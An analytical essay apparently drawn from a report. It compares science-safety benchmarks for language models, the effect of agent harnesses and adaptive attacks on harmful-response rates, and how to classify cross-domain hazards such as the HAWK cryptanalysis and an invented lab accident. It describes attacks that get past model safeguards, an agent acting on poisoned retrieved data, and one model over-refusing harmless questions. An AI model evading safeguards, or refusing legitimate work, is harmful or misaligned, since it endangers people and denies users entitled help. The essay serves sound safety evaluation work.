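SoSBench's results seem to confirm that models are least safe in pharmacy. It was the weakest field for 24 of the 26 general-purpose models tested. The average was 68% in pharmacy and 42% in chemistry. Jiang and colleagues think that developers have done less safety training for fields that earlier benchmarks neglected, which is plausible because chemistry and biology have appeared in safety tests for years.

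But the pharmacy questions in *ForesightSafety Bench* all come from SoSBench, so the agreement between the two benchmarks is not independent evidence. There also seem to be only 41 of these questions, since the published percentages all match that total. The models gave between 21 and 26 harmful responses, and the 95% confidence interval for a typical score of 24 out of 41 is roughly 43% to 74%.

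The medicine and psychology questions also come only from SoSBench, and those fields score close to the others, so the source alone does not explain pharmacy's high score. The content of the pharmacy questions probably matters more. They draw on a catalogue of commonly misused drugs and a US schedule of substances with accepted medical uses. For chemistry, SoSBench selected substances rated highest for both flammability and instability. A request about a prescription drug is easier to mistake for a legitimate one than a request about a powerful explosive.

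A difference in severity could produce a large gap even if a model treated both fields alike. Suppose it responds harmfully to 60% of mild requests and 5% of severe ones, whatever the subject. If 90% of the pharmacy requests are mild but only 10% of the chemistry requests are, the scores will be:

- pharmacy: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5%
- chemistry: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%

These invented figures come close to the real results without assuming any difference between the fields themselves. They do not prove that severity explains the real results, because neither benchmark reports the mix of severity within each field.

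SoSBench's tests of specialised models also suggest that the differences between fields come from the questions. All six models did worst in pharmacy, including those built for biology, chemistry and psychological counselling. The chemistry model, ChemDFM, had a rate of 88% in pharmacy and 45% in chemistry. If a model's expert knowledge made it dangerous, chemistry should have been among ChemDFM's worst fields.

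Some evidence suggests that the field itself matters. Jiang and colleagues tested two models, Mixtral and Zephyr, before and after applying a technique meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Mixtral fell from 79% to 57% in biology but only from 67% to 66% in chemistry, and no other field improved by more than a point. Since the questions stayed the same, differences in difficulty cannot explain this result. In Mixtral, at least, knowledge of biology was partly separable from knowledge of the other fields. The effect was much smaller in Zephyr, which fell from 93% to 87% in biology.

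### Why an attack can lower the score

Nine of the 13 models had a lower average ASR in science under attack than with plain requests. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 25% to 1.6%, and Kimi K2.5's from 27% to 6%. Attacks are meant to raise ASR, and they did for the other four models. Llama 3.3's rose from 26% to 53%.

The attacks themselves may have triggered some refusals. All five came from a public collection, so developers could have trained their models to detect them. A model that detects a familiar attack may refuse the whole message, including a borderline question that it would otherwise answer.

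The judge may also have overcounted harmful responses to plain requests. GPT-4o, the judge in most of these tests, may have labelled some acceptable scientific explanations as harmful, an error it would not make when a model refused to answer. The similarity of the plain scores supports this explanation. All 13 models averaged between 23% and 29% on plain requests, although their scores under attack varied widely. In SoSBench, by contrast, which used GPT-5 as its judge, pharmacy scores for plain requests ranged from 11% to 97%.

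*ForesightSafety Bench* offers another interpretation, that ordinary scientific wording can itself get past a model's safeguards, but says this needs further study. Specialists could settle much of the question by checking how many of a sample of the responses were actually harmful.

The scores for models under attack are also averages over several attacks. If four attacks always failed and one always worked, the average would be 20%, but anyone who knew which one worked would get an answer every time. When Jiang and colleagues tried a stronger attack on a smaller version of SoSBench, four models gave harmful responses to 86% to 100% of requests in every field, which left little room for fields to differ.

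### Scoring harm in parts

An ASR treats a vague answer about a minor danger and a usable plan for a major one as equal. *SciHazard*, published in July 2026, instead gives each response a score

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

where H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E, from 1 to 4, measures how practical the answer is, and N, also from 1 to 4, measures how much it adds to what people could easily find elsewhere. N is thus a version of the added-risk test for whether a risk is specific to a field.

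A vague answer to the most severe kind of request might have H = 5, E = 1 and N = 1, which gives 1.25. A complete and novel answer to a medium-severity request, with H = 3, E = 4 and N = 4, gives 3. An ASR would count each as one harmful response.

Specialists agreed more when they scored E and N separately than when they gave a single score for harm. Doctoral researchers scored 173 responses, with three people scoring each. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.81 for E and 0.77 for N, but only 0.57 for the single score. On a related measure, the automated version of the method reached 0.77 agreement with the specialists, compared with 0.41 for the strongest existing alternative.

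In another check, the team changed important values in answers so that the instructions would no longer work. With one of the two judge models, the average score fell by 27%. Adding safety warnings while leaving the harmful content in place changed it by less than 1%. If the judge had scored only tone, the warnings would probably have changed the score more than the altered values did.

SciHazard's 600 harmless questions use the same alarming vocabulary as its 2,400 hazardous ones but ask about detection, treatment or defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 55% of the hazardous questions and 75% of the harmless ones. Because it refused the harmless questions more often, the 55% looks more like a reaction to certain words than the moderate caution it would otherwise suggest.

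Models that refused more hazardous requests did not always give safer answers to the rest. OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of them, but the answers it gave had an average score of 3.37. GPT-5.4 refused only 19%, and its answers averaged 1.78. Systems that search the web and write research reports averaged 1.50 over all hazardous requests, compared with 1.14 for ordinary language models.

*SciHazard* covers 12 fields but reports its results by model rather than by field. It therefore cannot show whether models are safer in law than in chemistry, or whether the pharmacy gap would remain under a better scoring method.

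Its severity scale would also make such comparisons difficult. The strictest regulatory tier includes chemical weapons, the most tightly controlled illegal drugs and critical software vulnerabilities. Each is at the top of its own field's list, but a chemical weapon and an illegal drug are not equally dangerous. The scale reflects how strictly hazards are regulated within a field better than how much harm they could do.

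### One field, one model, very different results

In October 2026, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, kept the field constant and changed the software around the model. They took 50 harmful chemistry requests from *SafeSci* and gave them to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five scientific agents. Each agent used a different *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The underlying model was the same in each comparison, so the effect of the harness was

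ΔASR = ASR with the harness − ASR without it

A plain request counted as successful if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful response, which makes the figures higher than they would be with a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of producing a harmful response, the reported rate would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

With plain requests, GPT-5.2 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% both by itself and in the STELLA agent, but 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, had an ASR of 4% by itself and no more than that in any agent.

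An attack that adapted to the model's earlier responses had larger effects. It succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38% to 60% in the five agents. For GPT-6-Luna, the rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 56% alone and 36% to 76% in the agents, so a harness can also make a model safer.

Greater scientific ability does not explain the increases in harmful responses. ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's score on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 68%, and DrugAgent lowered it to 28%, but both made harmful responses more common. Turning off the tools in two of the agents, or the memory in one, made little difference. Lee, Sriram and Erichson do not know which part of a harness causes the change.

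The study is small. Each request accounts for two percentage points, the team ran the adaptive attack only once for each system, and GPT-5.5 did all the judging. No chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The rise from 2% to 72% is too large to attribute to chance, but some of the smaller differences could be noise.

In this study, chemistry looked very safe or very unsafe depending on the agent, so a model's chemistry score is weak evidence of how safe an agent built on it will be. The team tested only chemistry, so whether a harness has the same effect in other fields is unknown. RAND's tests with biological tools do not resolve this, because they mainly measured whether agents could use the tools.

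### What a fair comparison would need

Field labels currently predict a model's behaviour poorly. They can help developers find a particular set of questions that a model handles badly, such as SoSBench's pharmacy requests, and developers should fix that weakness whatever its cause. But no published result reviewed here justifies the claim that models are generally safer in one science than in another.

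A fair test would use requests of similar severity and difficulty across fields. Difficulty matters because a model may seem safe in a field when it does not know the answer. Jiang and colleagues found that lack of knowledge explained a minority of the safe responses in the five models they checked, but the share could vary between fields. SoSBench rates 57% of its requests as hard to answer, but does not break that figure down by field.

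The requests in each field should also ask for the same kinds of help. About 37% of SoSBench's requests are for harmful writing, such as misinformation, and 24% are for instructions. If one field's requests were mostly for misinformation and another's were mostly for weapons instructions, the test would compare two kinds of misuse as much as two sciences.

Each field also needs harmless controls. Suppose a model answers 60% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones in pharmacy, but only 10% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones in chemistry. The ASR makes chemistry look much safer, but the gap between harmless and harmful requests is 30 points in both fields. By that measure, the model is no better at telling them apart in chemistry. It is only more reluctant to answer, even when chemists ask legitimate questions.

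A test needs about 290 requests in each field to detect a difference between true rates of 20% and 30%, by the same calculation used to decide how many novices a trial of AI assistance needs. SoSBench has 500 in each field, which is enough, but a set of 41 is far too small. At least two teams should independently write requests for each field, so that one team's habits are not mistaken for a property of the field.

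Checking the judge would take the most time, because it may be more accurate in some fields than in others and would need checking in each. SciHazard's specialists spent an average of almost an hour and a half on each response. At that rate, checking 290 responses in each of 12 fields would take more than 5,000 hours for a single model, so the check would have to use a sample from each field.

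## Where does a hazard go when it spans research, industry and security?

Outside benchmarks, a hazard often belongs to several scientific fields, sectors or bodies of law at once, so somebody has to decide which label to use. A benchmark question has one subject because its author has already made that decision.

### Overlaps between fields and between sectors

Toxins are the standard example of a hazard that belongs to two fields. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is a chemical that a living thing produces. The Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lists ricin in its strictest schedule. This overlap does little harm in treaty law, because both treaties prohibit using ricin as a weapon. Classification matters more in a company framework that sets thresholds for biology but not chemistry, because a threshold then applies to ricin only if it is classed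 as biological.

Research and industry overlap when the same work takes place in both. An AI agent might run the same automated synthesis, with the same robot and chemicals, in a university laboratory and in a factory. US workplace safety rules include a separate standard for laboratories, which applies to small-scale work outside any production process. The factory has to follow general industrial rules, and stricter ones if it holds large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals.

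That division makes sense when scale determines the danger, but automation blurs it. A company could use one self-driving laboratory both to discover a compound and to make the first batches for sale. Databases that sort by sector have a related problem. If the same robot accident happened once in research and once in production, a coder might file one under education and the other under manufacturing, and a search of either sector would find only one of them.

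### The HAWK finding

Research and security can overlap without any dangerous material. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. An international team designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). In May, HAWK had become one of nine candidates in the third round of a US standards process (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

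HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that anyone who knew a certain extra symmetry of HAWK's lattice could halve the scheme's security in bits. Nobody had a usable symmetry of this kind until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found one. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher who guided the model was not a specialist in lattice cryptography.

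*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a HAWK key by repeatedly finding the shortest vector in a smaller lattice, which for HAWK-512 has 512/2 + 1 = 257 dimensions. The computation required by the best known methods grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension greatly reduces an attacker's work.

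The HAWK result is also a security event, though a limited one. It cut the estimated work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version the designers offered as a target for attacks, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code should break HAWK-256 in under four hours on one large server. The full-size versions remained impractical to attack, and no product used HAWK.

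The finding matters to industry because companies build products to published standards. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the announcement. Doubling its parameters would have restored its security, but they said this would make it uncompetitive. Mathematicians had a proof to check and standards officials had one fewer candidate, but corporate security teams had nothing to repair.

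The OECD's incident monitor classifies the event in *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) as an "AI Hazard" in the digital security industry, with "public interest" as the type of harm. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the label "Beneficial Use" does not apply because Claude looked for weaknesses that could cause harm. Anthropic calls the finding "cryptography research working as intended", because the standards process is meant to expose weak schemes before anyone relies on them.

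That description fits the facts better, although Anthropic has an interest in it. The explanation on the monitor refers to a future threat to Bitcoin, which does not use HAWK, and the attack does not extend to other lattice schemes. The "hazard" label is still defensible for the wider capability, because a model that can break a candidate scheme might later break one in use.

Other taxonomies would also have trouble classifying this case. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, and HAWK is not an AI system. Tang and colleagues' six fields do not include mathematics, and their intent labels do not cover a user who deliberately seeks an attack for a legitimate purpose. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the symmetry in June, a month before publication, but a criminal who found it could have kept it secret. Categories based on subject or sector would not record that difference.

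### One accident in six systems

An invented accident involves all these overlaps. A drug maker in the United States has an automated laboratory, where an AI agent chooses reactions and sends instructions to the equipment. Before each run, the agent checks a safety database that several companies share. An intruder alters an entry so that a dangerous combination looks harmless. The agent relies on the entry, the equipment carries out its instructions and a toxic gas escapes. Two technicians spend the night in hospital and recover.

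Tang and colleagues allow their categories to overlap, so much of this case fits their classification. The gas is a chemical risk, the false entry is an informational risk, and the impact is on human health. Their list of weaknesses in agents also includes "unreliable research sources", which fits a corrupted database. But the user was a chemist with a legitimate request, so the accident counts as an unintended consequence and the intruder's intent is not recorded.

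Coders using the MIT repository's scheme have to pick the most relevant subdomain. The one for security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems probably fits best, although the one for lack of robustness is also plausible. The entity facet is harder to code because a human corrupted the data, but the agent made the decision that released the gas. Slattery and colleagues use "Other" for risks that fit more than one level of a causal facet, but that label would be less informative here than either "human" or "AI".

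ATLAS is the most useful of the six for understanding the attack, because it lists corrupting the data that a model retrieves as a technique. A company safety framework would probably not cover the accident, because nobody used the model to make a weapon, the agent did not escape human control, and two injuries are far below the usual thresholds for catastrophic harm.

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near-harms that involve AI, so it could include the accident if someone made it public. The database's *List of taxonomies* shows three schemes: CSET's, which covers harms and sectors; Goals, Methods, and Failures, which covers technical causes; and MIT's. Together they could describe the accident fairly well, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. *Cyber Threat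 Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 1,366 incidents in the database as of March 2026.

Workplace safety law would produce the fastest official response. US employers must report a work-related hospital admission within 24 hours. The federal injury form has a question about which substance harmed the worker, but none about whether software chose the reaction or whether anyone tampered with the software's data.

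| System | Category | What is lost | Who would respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' classification | Chemical and informational; unintended; human health | The intruder's intent | The agent's developer, with chemists |
| MIT repository | Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | The gas and the injuries | Nobody directly, though policymakers may use the record |
| MITRE ATLAS | Corruption of data that a model retrieves | The gas and the injuries | The drug maker's security team |
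| Company safety framework | None | The whole accident | The model's developer, if the drug maker reports it |
| AI Incident Database | Physical harm, with a technical cause if known | The chemistry, unless the summary mentions it | Editors and, later, researchers |
| Workplace safety law | Toxic exposure at work | The agent and the tampering | The employer and safety inspectors |

Each response would be reasonable, but together they could leave out the most urgent step, which is to warn other companies whose agents could act on the same false entry. An inspector might order better ventilation while the security team closed off the intruder's access to the drug maker's systems. Under the categories in the table, nobody is responsible for warning the other companies.

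Even the number of incidents is uncertain. If the false entry caused releases at three companies, a security team would probably count one attack and safety inspectors three accidents. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such incidents as an open problem for AI incident databases.

The systems also differ on near misses. If the ventilation had removed the gas before anyone breathed it, the AI Incident Database could still record the event. It would probably not count as a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act, whose definition mainly covers harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 covers one kind of event before harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk, but this case involved no such deception.

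### How often do coders agree?

Two people who file this accident under the same taxonomy may still choose different categories. To measure agreement, researchers give the same cases to coders who cannot see each other's answers. The percentage of matching answers is easy to understand, but some matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders label 100 accidents as chemical, physical or informational. One uses the labels 60, 20 and 20 times, and the other uses them 50, 25 and 25 times. Coders who chose at random in those proportions would agree on (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.25) + (0.2 × 0.25) = 40% of the cases. If the two coders actually agree on 70%, then

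κ = (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5

Their agreement is halfway between chance (a kappa of 0) and perfect (a kappa of 1). By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

The MIT repository has published agreement figures only for choosing which documents to include. In a trial before the main screening, two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 titles and abstracts (91%). They also agreed on every full text in the 10% that both of them read, which would be about nine documents. If each reviewer had rejected about 90% of the documents in the trial, they would have agreed on 82% by chance alone, and the 91% would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.5.

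These figures do not cover the repository's categories. A single reviewer coded each risk in the repository, so the coding cannot show whether a second person would have chosen the same risk area or intent.

The most detailed figures on categories come from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which sorts organisations' responses to AI incidents, such as investigations, lawsuits and product withdrawals, into 32 subcategories. Two people independently gave each of 300 records up to five labels. Their overall agreement (kappa) was 0.76, but they chose identical sets of labels for only 81 records (27%).

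Both figures can be true because kappa treats every subcategory as a separate yes-or-no decision. On average, the coders disagreed on about 1.6 of the 32 decisions for each record, which is a low rate per decision but enough to make most of the complete descriptions differ. These disagreements matter much less for counting lawsuits across thousands of incidents than for recording one accident correctly.

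Agreement also varied widely between subcategories. The lowest kappa, 0.17, was for protections against conflicts of interest. Kappa tends to be low for rare categories even when coders mostly agree. For example, if two coders each applied a label to 5 of 300 records, with only one record in common, they would agree on 292 records (97%), yet kappa would be 0.19. Radiological accidents involving AI would presumably be rare enough to cause the same problem.

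The language model GPT-5-mini agreed with each coder more closely than the coders agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.88. This suggests that a model can do such coding about as consistently as a person. But the coders worked from lists of actions that the same model had extracted from news articles. If the model left out an action, nobody could label that action, and the omission would not show up as disagreement.

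An older and much smaller test, in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), gave a different result. Three of the paper's authors tagged five AI security incidents, and their overlap averaged 0.71, measured as shared labels divided by all distinct labels used. ChatGPT's overlap with them was only about 0.55. The people disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. Coders without chemical training might have similar trouble with the laboratory accident.

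*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect kappa of 1.00 for a taxonomy of AI failures, after its author and an engineer gave the same labels to 20 incidents. Some incidents were ambiguous. Invented legal citations, for example, could be labelled by mechanism (a model's false output) or by consequence (legal liability). Both coders labelled the ambiguous cases by consequence. Under that rule, the laboratory accident would be a poisoning. Coders who always labelled by mechanism could agree just as well and call it data tampering, so high agreement does not show that a category is the right one. With only 20 incidents, the true rate of disagreement could also be as high as about 14%.

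In another study, a low kappa reflects disagreement about priorities. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large differences, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Experts ranked the poisoning of an agent's persistent memory fourth, but it ranked sixteenth in the incident data. The experts may be worried about attacks that have not yet happened or that nobody has reported.

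None of these studies tested whether coders agree when assigning a scientific field. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), better definitions, examples and procedures can reduce the variation between coders but cannot remove it, which suggests that clearer rules would also only partly help with scientific field.

### Several labels or separate facets

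The simplest remedy is to let a hazard have several labels. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes separate fields for physical, environmental, economic, legal and other kinds of harm. The laboratory accident could then be recorded as a physical harm to the technicians and an economic harm to the drug maker, and a search for either kind of harm would find it.

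Extra labels give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree on each of eight yes-or-no fields 95% of the time, and disagreements are independent across fields, they will agree on all eight in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of cases. A list of labels also doesn't show how the labels relate. The labels "chemical" and "informational" could describe either a false entry that led to a gas release or a gas release that destroyed a company's records.

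Independent facets partly solve this problem because each label describes a different aspect of the hazard. A coder could record the mechanism as corrupted data, the harm as toxic exposure, the field as chemistry and the sector as pharmaceuticals. A security team searching by mechanism and a safety inspector searching by harm would then both find the same record.

Chin classifies catastrophic risks by seven facets: intent, whether the model succeeds or fails at its task, whether humans or AI are responsible, the number of agents, whether causes follow a simple chain, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is direct or a later effect. Responsibility has three options and the other facets have two each, which gives 192 combinations. The facets distinguish the laboratory accident, in which a person acted intentionally but the agent failed, from CBRN misuse, which Chin codes as humans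 intentionally using a capable model. But none of the facets records scientific field or sector, so a database of scientific hazards would need to add both.

More facets also mean more answers that are uncertain. Chin applies the seven facets to six risks, and 9 of the 42 entries in the summary are "variable". Two other entries contradict the main text, which describes the model's competence and the order of effects as variable for gradual loss of control, while the summary lists them as "competent" and "first-order". These slips are minor, but a large database would create more opportunities for them.

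A single answer per facet can also be wrong for part of an event. The intruder meant to corrupt the database, but neither the chemist nor the drug maker meant to release a gas, so "intentional" is correct for the corruption and "unintentional" for the release.

### Tracing the path from cause to harm

A pathway model solves that problem by describing each step separately. Chin draws each chain from hazard to harm as a flowchart, which helps to show where someone could intervene. For the laboratory accident, the steps and possible safeguards might be:

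1. An intruder changes the entry. The database's operator could check for unauthorised changes.
2. The agent plans an unsafe reaction. Its developer could make it consult a second, independent source.
3. The equipment starts the reaction. An interlock could stop it in unsafe conditions.
4. Gas reaches the technicians. Ventilation and alarms could protect them.

Each step now has its own mechanism, field and responsible party, so coders do not have to choose one for the whole event. A pathway also helps to show whether safeguards are really independent. Suppose that, once an entry has changed, the four safeguards fail with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 10% and 20%. If the failures are independent, the probability that the gas reaches someone is

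0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

But if the interlock takes its safety limits from the corrupted database, it may allow the same reaction that the agent does. In the worst case it provides no protection, and the probability rises to 0.02. The labels would be the same whether or not the interlock used that database.

Pathways take longer to produce than labels and are harder to count. Chin notes that each pathway represents a particular scenario and may leave out other plausible routes. Chin's models also contain no probabilities. Choosing where a pathway starts takes judgement too, since a security specialist might begin with the intruder, while a chemist might begin with the reactive materials already in the room.

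Some accidents happen because ordinary variations combine, not because a single part breaks. Popchanovska and colleagues describe an older method from safety research for such cases, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. A plausible but wrong output can pass through several steps that each work as intended. In the laboratory, the database returned the entry it held, the agent followed its instructions and the equipment carried out the agent's commands. An investigation that looked only for a malfunction might find none in the steps after the original change to the entry.

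Investigators also need the laboratory to have saved the entry as the agent read it. Otherwise, if the intruder later restored the original, they might not be able to tell tampering from an error by the agent. Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' existing memory systems may not support this kind of investigation. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy lets coders mark a cause as "known" or "potential", so they don't have to guess.

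Full pathways are therefore best for serious accidents and a sample of near misses. For the rest, separate facets for mechanism and harm would preserve the most useful distinction with much less work.

### Who takes the lead?

Better records will not help if each organisation waits for another to act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor", and recommends better coordination across fields within government. One way to coordinate is to name a lead body in advance for cases that several organisations share.

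The HAWK case shows how much a clear process can help. NIST was running the competition and had a public forum for comments, so Anthropic knew where to announce the attack. By then HAWK's designers had had time to examine the attack, and they could withdraw the scheme themselves. NIST then updated its status to withdrawn. The case was also unusually easy because no product depended on HAWK.

The laboratory accident has no equivalent process. A workplace safety regulator would be the most practical lead, since it would receive a report within a day and has the power to inspect the building. It would need cybersecurity specialists from another agency and a duty to warn the database's other users. The regulator might treat the case as a ventilation problem because its inspectors know ventilation best. Requiring it to bring in a second agency whenever an AI agent chose the action would reduce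 that risk but slow down simple cases.

The rule for deciding which cases are shared has to be more precise than a research category. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because they answer different questions, but that conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine what people must do. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. SB 53 allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company operating in both places could face different deadlines for the same event, before anyone has established whether it was an attack or an accident. A lead body could accept one early report and pass it on to the other authorities, but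 only if the law let that report meet every authority's requirements.
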